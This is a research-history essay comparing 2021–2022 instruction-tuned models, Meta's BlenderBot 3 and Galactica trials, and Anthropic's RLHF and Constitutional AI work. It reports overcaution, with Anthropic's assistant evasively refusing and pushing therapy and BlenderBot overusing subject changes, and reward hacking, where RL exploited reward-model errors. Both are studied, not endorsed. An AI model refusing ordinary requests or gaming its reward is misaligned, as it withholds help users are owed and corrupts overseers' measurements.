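For their InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether FLAN and T0 would have satisfied ordinary users. To remove the difference in base models, they fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on the data of T0++, the version of T0 with the most training datasets. FLAN's collection contained 1.2 million examples and T0's 96 million, so they sampled about a million of T0's.

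During training, they used their reward model to score each version's responses to customers' prompts. The FLAN version's score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped. They then asked labelers to judge responses from the best-scoring checkpoint of each version, which in both cases had seen 896,000 examples.

The FLAN and T0 versions did better than plain GPT-3, about as well as GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt, and worse than OpenAI's supervised model, which had learned from labelers' demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% (each ±4 points).

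Those two figures combine the effects of different data and of RLHF. The comparison with the supervised model is more useful here, because OpenAI made it and the FLAN and T0 versions by supervised fine-tuning of the same GPT-3. Apart from details such as the number of passes through the data, only the training data differed. Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 versions as slightly worse than the supervised model, which seems to understate the gap. Labelers preferred the FLAN version to the supervised model only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 version only 26.8% (each ±2). Fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations had therefore worked better than fine-tuning on nearly 900,000 examples from public datasets.

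Labelers in turn preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4% of the time. By this rough measure, replacing the public data with demonstrations mattered to them about as much as adding RLHF did.

Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons why the public data did poorly. First, researchers design academic datasets so that a computer can score the answers, which favours tasks such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI's examples of such prompts included requests for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career and for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, neither of which has a single correct answer. Second, even a large collection of public datasets covers a narrow range of the inputs that real users send.

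OpenAI ran this test on its own customers' prompts and used its own labelers as judges. Most of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees, so they did not represent the general public. The supervised model also had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same sources as the test prompts, and labelers working for the same researchers wrote its demonstrations. The result might have been closer with other users or other judges.

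### The reverse result on academic tasks

A month after the InstructGPT paper, researchers led from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington ran nearly the opposite test. For their paper, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra et al., 2022), 88 contributors assembled 1,616 language tasks, each with a written definition and examples of good and bad answers. The definitions averaged 57 words, compared with about 8 for FLAN's instructions. The researchers fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on 757 of the tasks to make Tk-Instruct, then tested it on 119 English tasks of other types. Every model in the test received the task's definition and two solved examples.

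The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order, so higher is better.

| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a solved example | – | 28.5 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 11 billion | 74.3 |

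Tk-Instruct comfortably beat InstructGPT, despite being a sixteenth the size and having no RLHF. Wang and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare its answers with the reference answers, and the crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's at least as good 77% of the time. In the two contests between the models, each seems to have won on the kind of request its developers had trained it for. OpenAI's test is the better guide to how well a chatbot would do, because its requests came from people who wanted something done.

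T0's score in the table is surprisingly low for a model trained to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues suspected that their long, structured task definitions differed too much from the templates T0 was trained on. Conversely, Sutawika and colleagues later found that a multilingual version of Tk-Instruct did much worse on their conversational templates than a model of the same size trained on similar ones. These models handled new tasks better than new wording and formats, which is a serious weakness in a chatbot because users phrase their requests however they like.

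Wang and colleagues found that performance rose steadily as they added tasks, but levelled off beyond 64 examples per task. This fits OpenAI's finding that the benefit of FLAN's data ran out early, and it suggests that a developer should spend money on more varied tasks before buying more examples of each. Their collection was far more varied than FLAN's, yet they acknowledged that its answers were still mostly short, perhaps because most tasks available in the field had short answers.

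### Larger collections in late 2022

*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, published in October 2022, describes how Google researchers combined data from FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions with other material, including worked reasoning, for a total of 1,836 tasks. They used the data to train Flan-T5, with up to 11 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion. Unlike the earlier FLAN paper, this one also included human ratings of answers to 190 open-ended questions, which called for things such as creativity, planning and explanation. The raters preferred Flan-PaLM to the untuned PaLM 79% of the time.

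That result shows that mostly academic data could improve open-ended answers, at least in a very large model. It doesn't show that Flan-PaLM was as good as InstructGPT, because the comparison was only with a base model, and OpenAI's FLAN-tuned version of GPT-3 had also beaten plain GPT-3. Nobody appears to have compared Flan-PaLM with OpenAI's supervised model on ordinary users' requests.

BLOOMZ, which Sutawika and colleagues released in November, shows more clearly what could go wrong. They fine-tuned BLOOM, at sizes up to 176 billion parameters, on an expanded version of T0's data in 46 languages. The release gave anyone with enough hardware an instruction-following model of GPT-3's size. As training went on, the model kept improving at classification and similar tasks, but at tasks that required writing, such as translation and summarization, smaller versions improved at first and then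 got worse.

The researchers traced the decline to short training answers, since most of the tasks involved only single sentences. When asked to complete programs, BLOOMZ wrote 70% fewer characters than the untuned BLOOM, and its first attempt was correct 12.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for BLOOM. The researchers had already adjusted the training so that long answers counted no more than short ones. This kept multiple-choice tasks from having too little influence, but it did not encourage longer answers.

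The most effective remedy they found was a crude minimum length for answers. Until an answer reached that length, the software ignored the special token that a language model produces to end it. This raised the BLEU score, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, by 9 points on one translation task. The improvement shows that the model could often write a better answer than it gave, and that training had taught it to stop too soon. A minimum length is a poor solution for a chatbot, however, because the right length depends on the request. A related model, mT0, responded to a request for an explanation with a question.

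Some of BLOOMZ's weaknesses may have come from BLOOM rather than the instruction data. Sutawika and colleagues considered BLOOM a poor starting point in several respects, including how its developers had divided the computing budget. The 13-billion-parameter mT0 beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ on held-out tasks, which they attributed partly to mT0's longer initial training. So openly available models lagged behind OpenAI's in more than one way.

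Two more projects appeared in December, a few weeks after ChatGPT. Meta's OPT-IML extended the usual approach to about 2,000 tasks. *Self-Instruct*, from a team that included some of the Super-NaturalInstructions researchers, addressed the shortage of realistic requests. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand and had plain GPT-3 generate similar ones, with answers, until they had about 52,000 instructions. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output.

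They tested the resulting model on 252 new instructions modelled on practical uses. In human ratings it clearly beat versions of GPT-3 trained on public instruction datasets, and it came within about five percentage points of text-davinci-001, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. A base model generated the training data, so the data did not depend on RLHF. The method required GPT-3, but not a large labelling team or customers.

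The table shows who could use each system.

| System | Date | Largest model | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | September 2021 | 137 billion | Code for the dataset public; model kept by Google |
| T0 | October 2021 | 11 billion | Models and templates public |
| Tk-Instruct | April 2022 | 11 billion | Models and data public |
| Flan-T5 | October 2022 | 11 billion | Models public |
| Flan-PaLM | October 2022 | 540 billion | Kept by Google |
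| BLOOMZ | November 2022 | 176 billion | Models and data public |
| *Self-Instruct* | December 2022 | 175 billion | Data and code public; GPT-3 itself available only through OpenAI |
| OPT-IML | December 2022 | 175 billion | Released for research |

Developers could have built a chatbot on T0, Tk-Instruct, Flan-T5 or BLOOMZ before ChatGPT appeared, but none of these models seems to have attracted a general audience as a chatbot. In 2023, the research group LMSYS turned Flan-T5 into a chatbot called FastChat-T5 by training it further on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The open models were useful starting points, but they still had to be trained on examples of what an assistant should do.

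### Missing data, and a method that was nearly good enough

Most of the gap between FLAN and an assistant came from the data. OpenAI's supervised model used the same basic method as its FLAN and T0 versions, but labelers much preferred the supervised model. *Self-Instruct* also supports this, because it brought GPT-3 close to an early OpenAI model by changing only the instructions and answers. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore produce a considerably more useful model than FLAN. It did not match InstructGPT in OpenAI's test, so the method also accounts for part of the gap. Later experiments such as LIMA, which used only 1,000 examples, addressed whether better demonstrations could have closed the rest.

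The public datasets also did little to teach a model to hold a conversation or refuse a request, both of which a usable chatbot needs to do. They consisted mainly of single requests with single answers. BigScience also excluded datasets with potentially harmful content from its collection of templates. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that T0 was trained on few of the harmful requests a public chatbot would have to refuse.

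Other laboratories could easily have collected better data. Ouyang and colleagues got most of the supervised model's prompts by asking labelers to invent varied tasks, to write instructions with several solved examples, and to write prompts that matched the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API. Only the last of these required potential customers. Google had already paid crowdworkers to hold and rate thousands of conversations for LaMDA, so it could have paid for 13,000 demonstrations.

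The FLAN and T0 researchers wanted to know whether a model could generalise to unfamiliar tasks, and datasets with short, checkable answers were ideal for that purpose. Prompts from OpenAI's paying customers showed that people mostly wanted help with writing and ideas. A laboratory without such customers had to find another way to learn what people would ask a chatbot to do. Meta tried to find out by letting the public talk to its chatbots online.

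## What happened when Meta put its chatbots in front of the public?

Meta released the first BlenderBot in April 2020, when the company was still called Facebook. Anyone could download it, unlike Meena, which Google had presented three months earlier but kept in house. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes versions with up to 9.4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then fine-tuned them on conversations between crowdworkers. In some conversations, two strangers got to know each other. In others, one person listened sympathetically to the other's troubles or discussed a topic with help from Wikipedia. The rest combined these skills.

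The researchers showed raters pairs of complete conversations, one with BlenderBot and one between a person and Meena that Google had published. In 75% of cases, the raters said they would prefer BlenderBot for a long conversation. Other researchers repeated the test with a 2.7-billion-parameter version for *LEGOEval* (2021) and got 72%. BlenderBot's appeal came partly from a minimum reply length, a crude fix that later helped BLOOMZ too. When raters compared conversations between copies of the model, they preferred the version with a 20-token minimum 83% of the time.

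The first BlenderBot had shallow knowledge and tended to repeat stock phrases. BlenderBot 2, which Facebook AI (2021) announced in July 2021, added internet searches and a memory that lasted across sessions. BlenderBot 3 followed on 5 August 2022. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters and was built on OPT-175B, a base model Meta had released in May. *BlenderBot 3*, the technical report by Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), argued that conversations with paid crowdworkers might not reflect what real users wanted. Meta therefore put the chatbot on a website where any adult in the United States could use it for free. Meta also let anyone download the two smaller versions and gave researchers the largest on request.

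### How BlenderBot 3 wrote a reply

One neural network carried out almost every step, and a code in its input indicated which step came next. Suppose a user mentions growing tomatoes on a balcony, then later writes that the leaves are turning yellow and asks what to do.

1. A separate safety classifier and a list of banned words check the user's message. If either flags it, the chatbot changes the subject.
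2. The network reads the message and outputs "do search" or "do not search". It makes a similar choice about whether to consult its memory.
3. It writes a query, such as "tomato leaves turning yellow", and the software sends this to a search engine called Mojeek. The network then copies out a relevant passage from the results.
4. It picks a stored note, such as "I grow tomatoes on my balcony".
5. It writes a reply based on the conversation, the passage and the note.
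6. The classifier and word list check the reply. If either flags it, the user sees a change of subject instead.

The network also summarised the user's message in a short note for later. If it needed neither a search nor a memory, it picked out something already mentioned in the conversation and built the reply around that. LaMDA had a similar search step, but drafted a reply before looking for evidence. BlenderBot 3 copied its evidence word for word to avoid making things up, so it could repeat search results that were wrong or out of date.

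BlenderBot 3 learned all this by supervised fine-tuning, without RLHF. Most of the data came from about 20 public datasets of questions, conversations and simple tasks such as booking a table. Meta also paid crowdworkers to talk to earlier chatbots, say whether the query, the search results or the reply had gone wrong, and write a better version. Correcting the intermediate steps helped most. In a trial on SeeKeR, an earlier Meta model that could search the internet, it raised the share of good replies from 49% to 57%, while correcting only the final reply raised it to 52%.

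According to Shuster and colleagues, the released version of BlenderBot 3 did not yet use Director, a method that steers each word away from replies people dislike. Meta's announcement gave the impression that it did. The chatbot also did not learn while people were talking to it. Meta planned to collect their conversations and train later versions on them.

### Tests with paid raters

Shuster and colleagues ran two main comparisons. In the first, crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each model and judged whether each reply was, for example, knowledgeable or engaging. In the second, the crowdworkers chose from about 1,000 tasks, asked the model for help over several turns, and marked each reply as good or not. The table gives percentages of replies. A dash means the model was not in that test.

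| Model | Knowledgeable | Engaging | Factually incorrect | Good replies on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 14.7 | 93.9 | 5.1 | 24.8 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 22.9 | 92.5 | 3.1 | 33.2 |
| SeeKeR | 41.0 | 84.0 | 3.8 | 49.3 |
| OPT-175B with a few-shot prompt | – | – | – | 43.0 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion | 46.3 | 89.0 | 3.3 | – |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | 46.4 | 88.1 | 2.1 | 64.8 |

In the conversation test, the largest BlenderBot 3 made fewer factual errors than a version with 3 billion parameters but was otherwise barely better. The task test is closer to what people later did with ChatGPT. BlenderBot 3 won it easily, but more than a third of its replies were still not good. It had an advantage because Meta had collected some of its training data in the same way.

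Shuster and colleagues also compared BlenderBot 3 with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 by asking both models about recent news and having people compare the answers. People judged BlenderBot 3's answer more up to date in 82% of pairs and more specific in 76%. This is unsurprising, since only BlenderBot 3 could search the internet, and text-davinci-002 often replied that it hadn't heard anything about the topic. The two were rated about equally truthful and interesting, and text-davinci-002's answer was judged more sensible in 57% of pairs. So BlenderBot 3 was not clearly better overall, even on questions that favoured a model with internet search. The test didn't include writing, coding or following detailed instructions.

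### The public trial

Reporters soon found embarrassing replies from BlenderBot 3. In the Fortune article *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) reported that the chatbot had repeated anti-Semitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. It had also claimed to be a plumber, and had called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a good businessman in one conversation and a bad person in another. According to ITPro Today, it told a Wall Street Journal reporter that Trump was still president and "always will be".

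Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the trial on 8 August in a note added to Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic.

These figures made the chatbot look better than it was, because most people never clicked a feedback button. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share between the launch and 17 November. Users had flagged about 2.2% of the chatbot's replies, but crowdworkers paid to judge a sample rated 16.9% as bad. The chatbot wrote about twelve replies per conversation, so a typical conversation contained about two bad ones.

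The most common faults were ignoring what the user had just said (6.4% of replies) and making no sense (6.0%). Only 1.1% of replies were inappropriate, but across 2.8 million replies that comes to roughly 30,000, enough to give reporters plenty of examples. Many users were trying to provoke the chatbot. In about 60,000 conversations, the safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. In those conversations, 2.4% of the chatbot's replies were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the others. Users were inappropriate far more often than the chatbot, with 10.3% of all their messages judged inappropriate.

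Some of this hostility may have come from the publicity. Before the launch, the few users Meta had attracted with advertisements were much less hostile. After the launch, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Meta or Zuckerberg.

Meta published the number of conversations but not the number of users, so the size of the audience is unclear. The counts suggest that interest faded quickly. If Meta collected 70,000 conversations in the first few days, it collected about 158,000 more by mid-November, or about 1,600 a day. This comparison is rough because the later total excludes conversations that users chose not to share. ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (Tiku, 2023).

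### Was it boring because it was safe?

Tiku reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the weak response on safety measures, saying in January 2023 that BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". That may be part of the explanation, since the chatbot changed the subject whenever its filters detected a sensitive topic. But the filters don't explain why so many replies made no sense, or why more than a third of replies to crowdworkers with ordinary tasks weren't good.

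Xu and colleagues' later experiments also suggest that Meta could have avoided much of the trade-off. They trained a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot to give the same stock suggestion to change the subject wherever an earlier version had said something unsafe. This made it very safe, but it overused the stock reply, and the share of its replies that an automatic scorer rated as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The researchers then varied the wording of the suggestion to fit the topic and trained the model not to change the subject in harmless conversations. The share of replies rated as good returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe, up from 59.8% before the safety training.

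### What the conversations taught Meta

The same researchers used the public's conversations to build an improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, which they presented in June 2023. Adding the conversations to the training data helped little, and imitating the users' side made the chatbot worse. The users' ratings were also unreliable. Crowdworkers thought that more than half of the replies users had flagged as nonsensical were good.

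A reward model trained on 94,000 ratings from users agreed with crowdworkers' judgements 80.7% of the time, while one trained on 23,000 ratings from paid crowdworkers agreed 88.8% of the time. The test favours the paid ratings, because crowdworkers also supplied the answers counted as correct. Even so, free public feedback did not fully replace paid labelling. The public mainly contributed realistic messages to respond to.

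To train BlenderBot 3x, the researchers used a reward model based on both kinds of rating, along with existing safety datasets, to label replies as good or bad. The chatbot learned to imitate the good ones, while a method called Cringe loss made each word of the bad ones less likely relative to another word the model might have chosen. The researchers then had the chatbot write new replies, labelled those and trained it again. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The test used 213 conversations without unsafe content, so the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to hostile users.

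This method is close to RLHF, though it doesn't use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. Xu and colleagues note that such methods can be seen as simple forms of reinforcement learning. But BlenderBot 3x is weak evidence of what Meta would have done without OpenAI, because it appeared about six months after ChatGPT and its creators knew the InstructGPT paper.

### Galactica's three days online

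Meta's other public trial of 2022 was even shorter. On 15 November the company released an online demonstration of Galactica, a model with up to 120 billion parameters trained on scientific papers and reference works. Galactica was meant to summarise research, solve problems and write scientific articles. It did well on standard tests. *Galactica* (2022) reports a score of 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM.

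Scientists who tried Meta's academic paper generator complained that it produced convincing nonsense. The New York Times (2023) reported that one user asked for a research paper on the history of bears in space and got one. Meta's team paused the demonstration on 17 November but left the models available to researchers, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

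ChatGPT also made things up when it appeared two weeks later, so false statements alone don't explain why Galactica failed. Galactica's purpose probably mattered too, because Meta had presented it as a way to get at scientific knowledge, and invented findings or references defeat that purpose. It was not a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT, whose users could ask for a poem or help with an email. Galactica was public for only three days, which was too short to learn whether people would have kept using it.

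### Was the base model too weak?

OPT-175B was about two years behind OpenAI's best work. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) called it comparable to GPT-3, which dates from 2020. By the time BlenderBot 3 went online, OpenAI had finished training the GPT-3.5 model it would base ChatGPT on. OPT-175B may not have been especially strong even for its size. Galactica's developers reported that their model beat it on BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tasks, despite being trained on scientific rather than general text (their abstract appears in *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review*, 2024).

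A better base model would not necessarily have improved BlenderBot 3, though. In 2023, Xu and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to Llama, a newer Meta model with strong results on standard tests. Crowdworkers rated 75.8% of the 65-billion-parameter version's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The researchers suggested that Llama might have done worse because it was smaller or had seen less dialogue in its original training. Meta's fine-tuning data taught a model to chat pleasantly and look things up, which made little use of a strong base model's other abilities. Meta did not release OPT-IML, its instruction-tuned version of OPT, until December 2022.

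### Was a free chat window enough?

BlenderBot 3 had a free chat window and as many parameters as GPT-3, and it could search the internet, which ChatGPT could not do at launch. It still failed to hold a large audience. This is evidence against the simplest version of a popular explanation for ChatGPT's success, that OpenAI took a model much like those already on its API and put it in a free chat window. Meta limited the trial to American adults and warned them that it was for research and entertainment, but neither explains the two bad replies in a typical conversation.

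BlenderBot 3's failure shows that a chat window wasn't sufficient for ChatGPT's success, though it may still have been necessary. The failure doesn't show that the lack of RLHF was to blame, because BlenderBot 3 also had a different base model from ChatGPT and learned from different examples. Any of these three differences could have held it back.

After ChatGPT's release, Popular Science reported LeCun's view that it was "not particularly innovative" in its techniques and that Google, Meta and several startups had very similar models. He may have been right about the techniques, but the chatbot Meta had built was much less useful than ChatGPT, which counts against his claim that the models were very similar. DeepMind and Anthropic were more likely to have had similar models, because both had trained their assistants with RLHF.

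## How far had DeepMind and Anthropic got with RLHF assistants by late 2022?

By December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Anthropic had an assistant that people could chat with, but it did not yet use RLHF. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They used a base model with 52 billion parameters, less than a third the size of GPT-3, and put a long prompt before every conversation. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it informally, before they had any tests to tune it against.

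Anthropic wanted its assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Helpfulness included asking for missing details, honesty included not overstating its own abilities, and harmlessness included politely refusing to assist with dangerous acts. None of the 14 example conversations in the prompt showed a refusal, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, apparently because this fitted the character they portrayed.

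Contractors used the assistant through a chat window, where they could ask for help with any text-based task. The window showed two responses to each message, and the contractors picked the better one. Anthropic used these choices first to compare models and later to train them.

### Moving the prompt into the model

The 4,600-word prompt probably took up well over half of the 8,192 tokens the model could process at once. Fine-tuning the model on the 14 conversations would free that space, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrated this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next, while a model trained on the list does not predict that a new text will begin with 64, though it soon continues the sequence correctly once the text starts counting.

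The researchers instead used *context distillation*, which trains a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. The loss is:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

*C* is the prompt and *X* is text that follows it. The original model with the prompt gives the probabilities *p*₀, and the copy without the prompt gives *p_θ*. The KL divergence, *D*_KL, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they match. Suppose the prompted original gives a 60% chance to a word that would begin a helpful reply, and the copy gives it 10%. If all other words are grouped together, the divergence is 0.75. If training raises the copy's probability to 50%, the divergence falls to 0.02.

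Context distillation needs no human work beyond writing the prompt, and it reduced quality only slightly. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. The whole study used about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of models, but this kind of test can miss differences in capability. The contractors saw little difference between the 13-billion-parameter model and the 52-billion-parameter one. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable, and attributed the result to the contractors' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly.

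The prompted assistant still made things up when people questioned it. Askell and colleagues also doubted that prompting could make a model honest about itself, because the model might only imitate an honest-sounding assistant and, for example, imply that it could book a flight.

Another experiment in the same paper gave Anthropic a reason to try RLHF. The researchers compared models that had learned to imitate good examples with models that had learned from pairs of better and worse ones, and tested how well each could tell good from bad. Learning from pairs worked much better when quality came in degrees, as it does in summaries and most of what people ask chatbots for, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. It made little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong.

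### Training on choices

Bai and colleagues described the next version in April 2022. They followed the RLHF procedure from OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization but left out InstructGPT's first stage, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations written by people. Reinforcement learning started from the context-distilled model instead.

Nearly all the human input was choices between two responses. In one version of the task, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response at each turn. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, and the response they rejected was treated as the better one. The researchers kept the two datasets separate, which let them vary the balance between them. They collected about 162,000 comparisons in three batches.

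| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Mostly the same model with reranking, usually from 16 candidates | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic's reward models had up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for OpenAI's. Anthropic trained its models first on public data that contained judgements of quality, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and then on the crowdworkers' choices.

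The weekly replacement addressed a weakness of RLHF. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, but reinforcement learning soon produces responses that score higher than almost any of them. To measure the problem, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score highly on one reward model and also scored it with the other. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores rose increasingly above the second's, a sign that the assistant was exploiting the first model's mistakes.

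To fix this, they gave crowdworkers the best assistant so far, collected comparisons of its responses, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant on the enlarged dataset. They repeated this for about five weeks. To check that the benefit did not come only from more data, they also trained two assistants on the same number of comparisons, one using only the first batch and the other using equal shares of all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three.

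### How much did the training help?

Bai and colleagues reported their comparisons as Elo scores, a system that chess players use for ratings. If two models have scores *E_A* and *E_B*, the predicted chance that a crowdworker prefers model A is:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores have an even chance of winning a comparison. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. The 53% preference for the prompted model over the distilled one in 2021 corresponds to a lead of only about 20 points.

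On this scale, RLHF improved the context-distilled model's helpfulness and harmlessness far more than enlarging the model did. The assistants from the weekly process did best. An assistant trained only for helpfulness was even more helpful, but much easier to provoke into harmful responses. The gains were smaller than the reward model predicted, partly because the crowdworkers' live conversations differed from the ones used in training.

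Bai and colleagues also tested reranking without reinforcement learning. The context-distilled model generated 1, 4, 16 or 64 candidate responses, and the reward model picked one. Results clearly improved with more candidates. The researchers judged that their best RLHF assistants did about as well as reranking from 64 candidates, or better, but they called the comparison very rough because the reranking test came from an earlier stage of the project. If the comparison is right, Anthropic could have offered something close to its RLHF assistant without reinforcement learning. It would have had to generate 64 responses for every one it showed, and users would have had to wait for all of them. It would still have needed the crowdworkers' comparisons to train the reward model.

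The larger models did about as well or better on standard tests after RLHF, though some researchers had feared they would do worse. Bai and colleagues used seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Without solved examples in the prompt, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored better on average after RLHF. With solved examples, they scored about the same, while smaller models got worse. Models that had trained on Python code also became somewhat better at programming after RLHF, but giving them a prompt with a few coding examples instead worked slightly better.

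Anthropic hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, then had its assistant respond to the same prompts. To avoid picking flattering samples, the researchers generated 17 responses to each prompt and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's response to the writer's about 57% of the time. They preferred the responses of a version trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

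Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. Many of the writers' questions were easy for a language model, and some were not requests anyone would really bring to an assistant. The assistant easily improved on one writer's explanation of fracking, which was two sentences long and included a questionable statistic. Its account of the origin of the word "gaol" was fluent but contained mistakes that few readers would notice without a reference book. Crowdworkers can't reward accuracy if they don't check for it, and in training they often preferred responses with broken web links.

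The assistant could also fail at very simple things. When a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, it said yes. The researcher pointed out that seven is five plus two, and it replied that addition was a separate matter.

Still, unlike LaMDA, it was a general assistant. When a researcher asked it to write to a job candidate who had impressed the company, it drafted a usable email offering her a more senior role. When the researcher jokingly asked it to add a warning about the drinks in the cafeteria, it revised the draft and kept the rest. This is much closer to how people later used ChatGPT.

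### An outside comparison

Outside researchers tested Anthropic's model alongside OpenAI's in November 2022. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tasks, such as answering questions, summarizing news and classifying reviews. Most prompts contained up to five solved examples. For each task, the researchers compared every pair of models and counted how often each model was more accurate than its rival.

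OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of these comparisons. A Microsoft and Nvidia model with 530 billion parameters came second, and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model came third. T0++ finished outside the top ten. The test put T0++ at a disadvantage, because its developers had designed it for prompts without solved examples. It still ranked in the top three on at least one question-answering task.

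Liang and colleagues took the high rank of Anthropic's model as evidence that instruction tuning and human feedback improve accuracy efficiently. The results fit that explanation but do not establish it. Bai and colleagues had found that RLHF left their models' scores about the same when the prompt contained solved examples, as it did in most of these tests, so the high rank may be due largely to Anthropic's base model. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which easily outperformed Anthropic's model, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, although RLHF may have influenced its training examples indirectly.

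The question format also strongly affected the results. On a set of science questions, Anthropic's model and Meta's OPT-175B scored within three points of each other when the software rated each possible answer separately and adjusted for how likely the answer was on its own. When the prompt listed all the answers together, as in an exam, Anthropic's model scored 69.6% and OPT-175B 30.9%. The exam format is more like a real request, so this difference favours Anthropic's model as the basis for a chatbot.

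OpenAI led by a wide margin on some abilities that matter to users. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, text-davinci-002 chose the right answer 62% of the time and Anthropic's model about 36%. On school mathematics problems, text-davinci-002 scored 35%, and no model outside OpenAI scored above 16%. These results suggest that a chatbot from Anthropic would have been less accurate than one built on GPT-3.5, though the tests did not measure how well a model holds a conversation.

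### Replacing refusals with explanations

Anthropic's assistant was often evasive. At one stage of the project, it recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced the evasiveness to their red-teaming data. Crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but rarely included a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Replies like "I can't answer that" were easy to learn and scored well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

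Anthropic published a better solution in December 2022. ChatGPT was already out, but work on this scale must have begun well before. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the crowdworkers' judgements of harm with a model's own, guided by short written principles. The method has two stages:

1. An RLHF assistant that has trained only for helpfulness responds to a harmful request. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it might recommend an app. The researchers then tell it to criticise its response according to a principle and to rewrite it. The new version might say that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and could be illegal. A base model then learns to imitate the rewritten responses, along with the helpful assistant's ordinary ones.
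2. The new model writes pairs of responses to harmful requests. Another model reads a principle, such as one asking which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, and estimates which response fits it better. These estimates and human comparisons for helpfulness train a reward model, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows.

Each stage used 16 principles. The second stage also used about 183,000 comparisons by a model and 135,000 by people. In crowdworkers' tests, the resulting assistant was less harmful than Anthropic's earlier kind at a given level of helpfulness. It almost never evaded a question, and usually explained its objections. Part of its advantage came from new instructions telling crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to a bare refusal. When the researchers trained it for too long, it became preachy or added stock phrases telling users they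 were valued.

The first stage alone produced a model that was less helpful than the RLHF assistants, even though it was trained on responses that one of them had written and corrected. Constitutional AI therefore reduced the need for human labels but did not show that a developer could do without RLHF.

### From Gopher's prompt to Sparrow's rules

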